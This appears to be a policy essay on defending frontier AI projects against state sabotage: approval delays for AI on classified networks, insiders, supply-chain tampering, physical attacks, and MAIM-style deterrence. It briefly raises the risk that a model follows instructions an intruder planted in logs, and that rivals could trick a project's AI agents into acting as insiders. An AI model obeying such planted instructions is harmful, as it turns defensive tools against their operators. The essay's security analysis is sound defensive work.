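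Defenders need a model that will read attack code. But a model that rarely refuses anything might be more likely to follow instructions an intruder has planted in a log. It would be safer to remove only the refusals that interfere with security work, and to test the model on records of real attacks before it goes behind the air gap.

### Ways around the delay

A government can set aside many of its own rules. In January 2026 the Pentagon made the ability to use the latest models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying AI. It also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Carroll notes that officials have sometimes given approval over the phone, so in an emergency a model could be cleared to run the same day. The model would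 still need chips, access to the right logs and time to learn the network.

Ordinary reform has been slower. Officials have been trying to fix the approval process since about 2013. In April 2025 the Pentagon's acting technology chief announced a fast track that would use AI to shorten it (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate*), and Stanley's office is now testing AI agents that write the paperwork, though an official must still be willing to accept the risk. Carroll still considered the process a major obstacle in August 2026.

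A project run by an AI company can avoid the delay much more easily, because its strongest model is already inside the secure site when training ends, along with the chips to run it and the engineers who know it best. The company doesn't need a military ATO to use its own model on its own network, and it can let the model read every log. It could therefore air-gap its training cluster and still use its newest model to defend it.

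That advantage could disappear if the government took over the project and moved it to a classified network. The engineers would need clearances, and much of their software would need approval. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, mostly because they lack AI agents and other connections. This is one person's estimate about ordinary office work, but a project that lost even a small part of that speed could lose its lead.

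A state would probably do better to let the company isolate its own project and to give a few key employees clearances so they can receive secret warnings about attacks. Even this would need new facilities. Nevo judges that no existing one can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and proposes starting with small secure sites that run models but don't train them.

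### What is known about China

China's state secrets law has similar rules. It requires officials to inspect a classified computer system before it goes into use, and it restricts connections to public networks. China publishes even less than the United States about how long approvals take, so outsiders can't tell which country's defenders wait longer. Chinese officials may well be as reluctant as American ones to approve something that could leak secrets.

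China seems better placed to get what it wants from suppliers, because they are legally required to support intelligence work. A public court fight like Anthropic's is hard to imagine there. Withers also reports that dozens of Chinese government-backed programs are developing automated tools for finding and exploiting flaws, many of which link universities and companies with the military. Some of the universities have ties to state hacking groups and also study how to detect intruders.

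Computing power is probably a tighter limit for China, because American export controls restrict its supply of the best chips. Every isolated network needs its own chips, and they sit partly idle when nothing is wrong. A country short of chips would have to choose between guarding its secret networks with large models and using the same chips to catch up.

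## If software hardens, where does sabotage move?

A rival that can no longer break into an AI project's software can still recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or attack the power supply. Hardening the software prevents sabotage only if the rival finds these methods too expensive, too slow or too risky.

### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Airport security is the best-studied case of attackers changing their methods. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in early 1973. William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* estimates that the screening prevented 41 to 67 hijackings from 1973 to 1976, a period in which 11 took place.

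Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had switched to other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts each count from the recent counts of all types, and tests whether the counts changed when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch, which left the total number of incidents unchanged.

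A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, pooled several studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period (usually three months) and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no clear change overall. But the reviewers found only seven reasonably rigorous studies of any counterterrorism policy among more than 20,000 publications. Enders and Sandler worked on three of the seven, so the pooled figures give their result only weak independent support. The US Justice Department also cautions, in its CrimeSolutions database, that the findings may not apply to today's airports.

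*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) casts some doubt on the idea that terrorists switched from hijacking to other attacks. It covers 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with detailed information on 828. The security policies it examines made hijackings by non-terrorists less likely but had no clear effect on hijackings by terrorists. If terrorists kept hijacking planes as often as before, the rise in other attacks must have had another cause. Either way, better airport security didn't make the most committed attackers give up. A government that fears domination by a rival is probably more like these attackers than like someone who hijacks a plane for ransom.

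### When a state would switch

In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), Enders and Sandler explain terrorists' switching between methods of attack as a response to prices. A terrorist group divides a limited budget among methods so that an extra dollar achieves about as much in each. If the authorities make one method harder, the group moves money to the others. If those methods cost more, the group can carry out fewer attacks with the same money, half as many if each attack costs twice as much.

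For a state that wants to stop an AI project, money matters less than time and the risk of retaliation, so a missile is a poor substitute for a cyberattack even if the state already has missiles. Different agencies also run different kinds of operations. A hacking team that loses access can't start recruiting spies a week later, although another part of the same government may have been recruiting them for years.

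Switching can also make attacks more violent. According to Enders and Sandler, better security at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, which usually injured nobody, but led to more assassinations of staff outside them. Lum and colleagues found no clear overall effect from protecting embassies and diplomats, so this example is less certain than the fall in hijackings.

The main alternatives to a cyberattack compare roughly as follows. The cost and delay for a covert physical attack come from Harris and Harris, and the other entries are rough judgments.

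| Method | Cost of the operation | Preparation | Deniability | Likely delay to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting an insider | Low to moderate | Months to years | Good, unless the insider is caught and talks | Hours to months |
| Tampering with hardware | High | Years | Good | Weeks to months |
| Covert physical attack | As little as $20,000 | Weeks to months | Moderate | Six months to a year at one site |
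| Missile strike | High, plus the risk of war | Days to weeks | Almost none | A year or more at each site hit |

### Insiders

An employee already has access and knows which systems matter. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China's government puts pressure on researchers through relatives in China. The pressure may start with limits on a relative's career or health care and go as far as imprisonment. A senior researcher at one leading American company said well over half of its researchers were born abroad. Most of these sources are anonymous, and the share of foreign-born researchers doesn't show how many have been approached or how many would agree to help.

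Excluding all foreign researchers would probably damage an American project more than most saboteurs could. Harris and Harris instead want a better system for vetting and clearing these researchers. They say the existing Top Secret process is slow and ignores useful information, including much of what is public. An AI could read far more records than a human investigator, in any language.

But screening has the same problem as intrusion detection, because very few of the people it checks are saboteurs. Suppose that 5 of a project's 2,000 employees work for a rival, and that screening flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag four agents and about 100 innocent people. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, it would flag only about ten innocent people, and investigators could look into each case properly.

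A recent case at OpenAI shows what evidence such an investigation can draw on. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that US authorities charged an engineer there in October 2026 with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. According to the complaint, as described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), staff found the device on September 30, about two days after it was installed, in a room where executives discuss confidential research. The engineer had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings there. Investigators cite security video, questions the engineer allegedly typed into a workplace tool about where executives met, and prompts about building a recorder that were sent from a chatbot account linked to the engineer's spouse.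 The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

The charge concerns spying, but such conversations could also help a saboteur. If the allegations are true, an ordinary employee got a recorder into one of the company's most sensitive rooms, but left enough evidence for an arrest within two weeks. AI could search records for such evidence continuously instead of after the fact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. This seems most plausible for sabotage by insiders, because a project can watch its own staff far more closely than its suppliers. However, researchers who dislike constant monitoring may leave.

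Automation should also leave a rival with fewer people to recruit. If each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a saboteur, a project with 2,000 employees has an 86% chance of getting at least one each year. With 200 employees, the chance is 18%. But each of the 200 would probably control more of the project, and a rival could put far more effort into recruiting each one. The project can make it harder for a single insider to sabotage it by requiring two people to approve any change that is difficult to undo. A rival could also use the project's AI agents as insiders, though it would have to trick them rather than bribe them.

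### Hardware

A rival can tamper with equipment before the project receives it, and repairing the project's software may not remove the tampering. Harris and Harris say most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also warn that someone who broke into the right supplier's network could alter the firmware, or built-in software, of chips before they reached their buyers.

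Tampering with components takes a long time to prepare and is hard to aim. Factory workers may not know which data center will receive a component, so the rival may have to alter thousands to get one into the right data center, and each altered component increases the chance of discovery. If the project is air-gapped, the rival may also be unable to trigger the failure remotely. It would then have to choose the timing years in advance, before it knew whether the project was dangerous.

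AI can help engineers compare images, firmware and power use across a whole delivery. Suppose a rival has altered 5 of 10,000 circuit boards. If engineers inspect 300 at random, they have only a 14% chance of picking any of the five. If AI did most of the inspection, they could check all 10,000. But if every board has the same alteration, none will look unusual, so the engineers need a trusted design for comparison. Harris and Harris doubt that inspection would be enough against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the equipment, which would take years to arrange.

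A rival that makes parts for the project can also slow it by delivering them late, without tampering with anything. Harris and Harris expect Chinese deliveries of transformers, generators and other equipment to slow without explanation as China keeps more for its own data centers. The leader would find it hard to distinguish this from a normal shortage or to justify retaliating. AI may help engineers redesign equipment to use other parts, but someone still has to manufacture those parts.

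### Power, cooling and buildings

The cheapest way to cause a long delay may be to attack the equipment that powers or cools a data center. A former special forces operator who inspected an American AI data center worth about $2 billion for Harris and Harris estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, partly because replacement parts are scarce.

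These are two people's estimates for one site, and outsiders can't check them because the published report leaves out the method. But someone seems to have tried a similar attack. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, writes that Harris and Harris learned of an attack on a component of another data center that would have shut it down for months had it succeeded. The operator said that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack, so it may cost more than $20,000 once owners install them.

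AI will probably let attackers use cheap drones in larger numbers with fewer skilled pilots, and help guards spot drones and intruders sooner. It speeds up physical repairs much less than software repairs, because even with a perfect plan for replacing a transformer, someone still has to build the new one.

Better protection against cyberattack could make physical attacks more attractive. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson recommends redesigning critical equipment so that no digital command can cause the worst failures. For example, a mechanical valve can release dangerous pressure whatever the control computer does. Such a design would protect a cooling system from cyberattack even by a rival with better AI, but not from someone with physical access to it.

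Spare equipment and additional sites help against both. Suppose a project divides its chips equally among five sites, and its progress depends only on its total computing power. Losing one site for six months delays the project by about five weeks instead of six months. To stop the project completely, a rival would have to hit all five sites at about the same time, which takes more people and leaves more evidence. The benefit is smaller if the project's most important training run needs more chips than four sites can provide.

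### Whether closing the cyber route leads to missiles

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence will depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". In their example, a state mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. The state might fire missiles at the site and risk nuclear war. A mistaken cyberattack would usually do far less harm.

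Their conclusion depends on every covert method failing, and hardened software blocks only one of them. In the review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney lists several steps between cyberattacks and missiles, including secretly hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, and assassinating AI researchers. A rival shut out of the leader's software would therefore probably turn first to covert physical sabotage. Such sabotage is less dangerous than a missile strike, but it could kill people on the leader's soil, and the leader might respond with force.

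Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. That is reasonable as long as cyberattacks work, but much less so once they don't. MAIM's proposers could reply that threatening a physical attack might be enough to stop the leader. But the leader would have to believe the threat, and a threat to bomb a commercial data center in a nuclear-armed country is harder to believe than a threat to hack it.

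For the same reason, hardening might prevent sabotage altogether. Delaney points out that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided major direct wars with one another. If the only remaining options could start such a war, most governments would probably not attack.

Some invented numbers show when each side of this argument is right. Suppose a rival values an attack at its chance of success times the benefit of stopping the leader, minus the expected cost of retaliation:

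- A cyberattack has a 50% chance of success today and 5% after hardening, and costs 5.
- A covert physical attack has a 50% chance and costs 50. Better guards would cut the chance to 5%.
- A missile strike has an 80% chance and costs 400.

The rival's best choice, with its value in parentheses, is then:

| Benefit of stopping the leader | Software not hardened | Software hardened | Software hardened and sites guarded |
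|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (worried) | Cyberattack (20) | No attack | No attack |
| 200 (alarmed) | Cyberattack (95) | Covert physical attack (50) | Cyberattack that will probably fail (5) |
| 1,000 (fears for its survival) | Cyberattack (495) | Covert physical attack (450) | Missile strike (400) |

Hardening stops the worried rival from attacking. It makes the alarmed rival switch to physical sabotage until guards block that too. But the rival that fears for its survival chooses a more dangerous method each time the leader blocks one. So a higher threshold probably deters sabotage by most rivals at most times, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning applies to the few cases that could lead to war. Those cases become more likely as the leader approaches an intelligence recursion.

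The leader can try to deter a strike by promising severe retaliation. If a rival stood to lose 1,000 from a missile strike instead of 400, even the most frightened rival would do better with a cyberattack that will probably fail. Harris and Harris want data centers to be secure enough that the United States could at least identify an attacker, since it can't credibly threaten retaliation otherwise. But perhaps no threat would deter a government that expects to lose everything by waiting. Reducing its fear is safer. If the leader could persuade the most frightened rival that stopping the project is worth only 200, a missile strike would no longer make sense, even if it meant losing only 400.

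If the rival can no longer rely on cyberattacks, the leader could also lose an early warning. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the threat and leave time to negotiate before a war. A failed cyberattack can still give that warning if the leader detects it and identifies the attacker. The leader therefore has a reason to tell the rival privately that it detected the attempt, rather than just blocking it.

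The leader can also choose protections that work against several methods, as Enders and Sandler recommend for terrorism. Guards stop a person with a bomb but not a missile, whereas spreading the project over many sites makes both less effective. If this cut a missile strike's chance of success from 80% to 30%, the strike would no longer be worthwhile even for the most frightened rival in the example. Delaney suggests building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. That advice is for people who want sabotage to remain possible, but remote sites would limit the harm under either strategy.

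Even widely spread sites are vulnerable to the last step on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would damage electronics across the continent. Delaney considers this far less likely than a cyberattack, but a rival that has lost every smaller option and still expects to be destroyed has less reason to rule it out.
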